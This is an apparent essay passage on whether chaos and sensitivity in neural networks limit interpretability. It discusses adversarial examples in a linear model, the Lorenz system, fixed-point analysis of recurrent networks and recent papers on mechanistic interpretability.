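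A network with a single linear layer can have adversarial examples too. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01, and chooses the class by the sign of the result. If every pixel is raised or lowered by 0.01, whichever pushes the result toward the other class, the small effects add up and the result moves by 1. If the direction is random for each pixel, the effects mostly cancel and the result typically moves by only 0.01. This network has no repeated step, so adversarial examples require a large gain in some direction but not chaos.

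Later work has made more practical use of finite-time growth. Kuehn and Wöhrer, for example, made a model more robust by penalising growth early in its computation. But finding where a network is sensitive doesn't always reveal why it fails. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studied how typing errors and similar corruptions cause language models to fail. The layers most sensitive to the corruption were not the ones responsible for the failures. In the two models with the clearest measurements, a layer's sensitivity was negatively correlated with its responsibility for the failures.

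### Being sensitive and being hard to understand

*Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) argues directly from chaos to a limit on interpretability. It studies networks made of coupled oscillators, which seem easy to interpret because their states are positions and velocities that one can plot. After training, their Lyapunov exponents were positive over much of the range of damping. The paper concludes that the reason a given input leads to a given output is no clearer than in any other chaotic system, and adds that Lorenz's system remains unpredictable although it consists of only three equations:

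dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The argument is right that long-run prediction fails in this way only if the system is chaotic in the strict sense. Tracing why a particular input led to a particular output is also difficult if small details matter, but a large gain over a fixed number of steps is enough to cause this difficulty.

Lorenz's system also shows that one can understand a chaotic system quite well. It has three fixed points, one at the origin and one at the centre of each wing of its attractor. Near the centre of a wing, orbits spiral outwards until they cross to the other wing. Nobody can forecast far in advance how many turns an orbit will make before each crossing, but the fixed points explain why the crossings happen.

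In 2013, Sussillo and Barak applied the same idea to trained recurrent networks by searching for fixed points and studying how small deviations from them behave. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point show which deviations grow, shrink or rotate. One of their networks had to remember three on/off values. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and input signals moved the state between them. Jaca and colleagues cite this work as an example of dynamical tools making a network's function interpretable. The method requires a network that applies the same rule repeatedly, so it suits looped models such as Huginn better than ordinary feedforward networks.

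A network can also be insensitive and still hard to explain. Dividing an image classifier's final scores by a million makes it a million times less sensitive, but its inner workings are as hard to understand as before.

A different argument for limits on interpretability is that networks may be irreducibly complex. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formulates the opposing view as the principle of "Explanatory Optimism", a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. It could be false if some of these algorithms have no description much shorter than the weights themselves. That would be a fact about the length of descriptions, and it could hold for a network that shrinks every small difference. (A network that memorises a million unrelated facts may have no short explanation either, but the conjecture covers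 only what generalises.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes practical limits that do not depend on chaos either. An analysis may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others, and the relevant computation may be spread over many parts of a large model. Most current methods for finding circuits explain only a single token. Sensitivity could add most to the difficulty in long answers, because each generated token becomes input for the tokens that follow.
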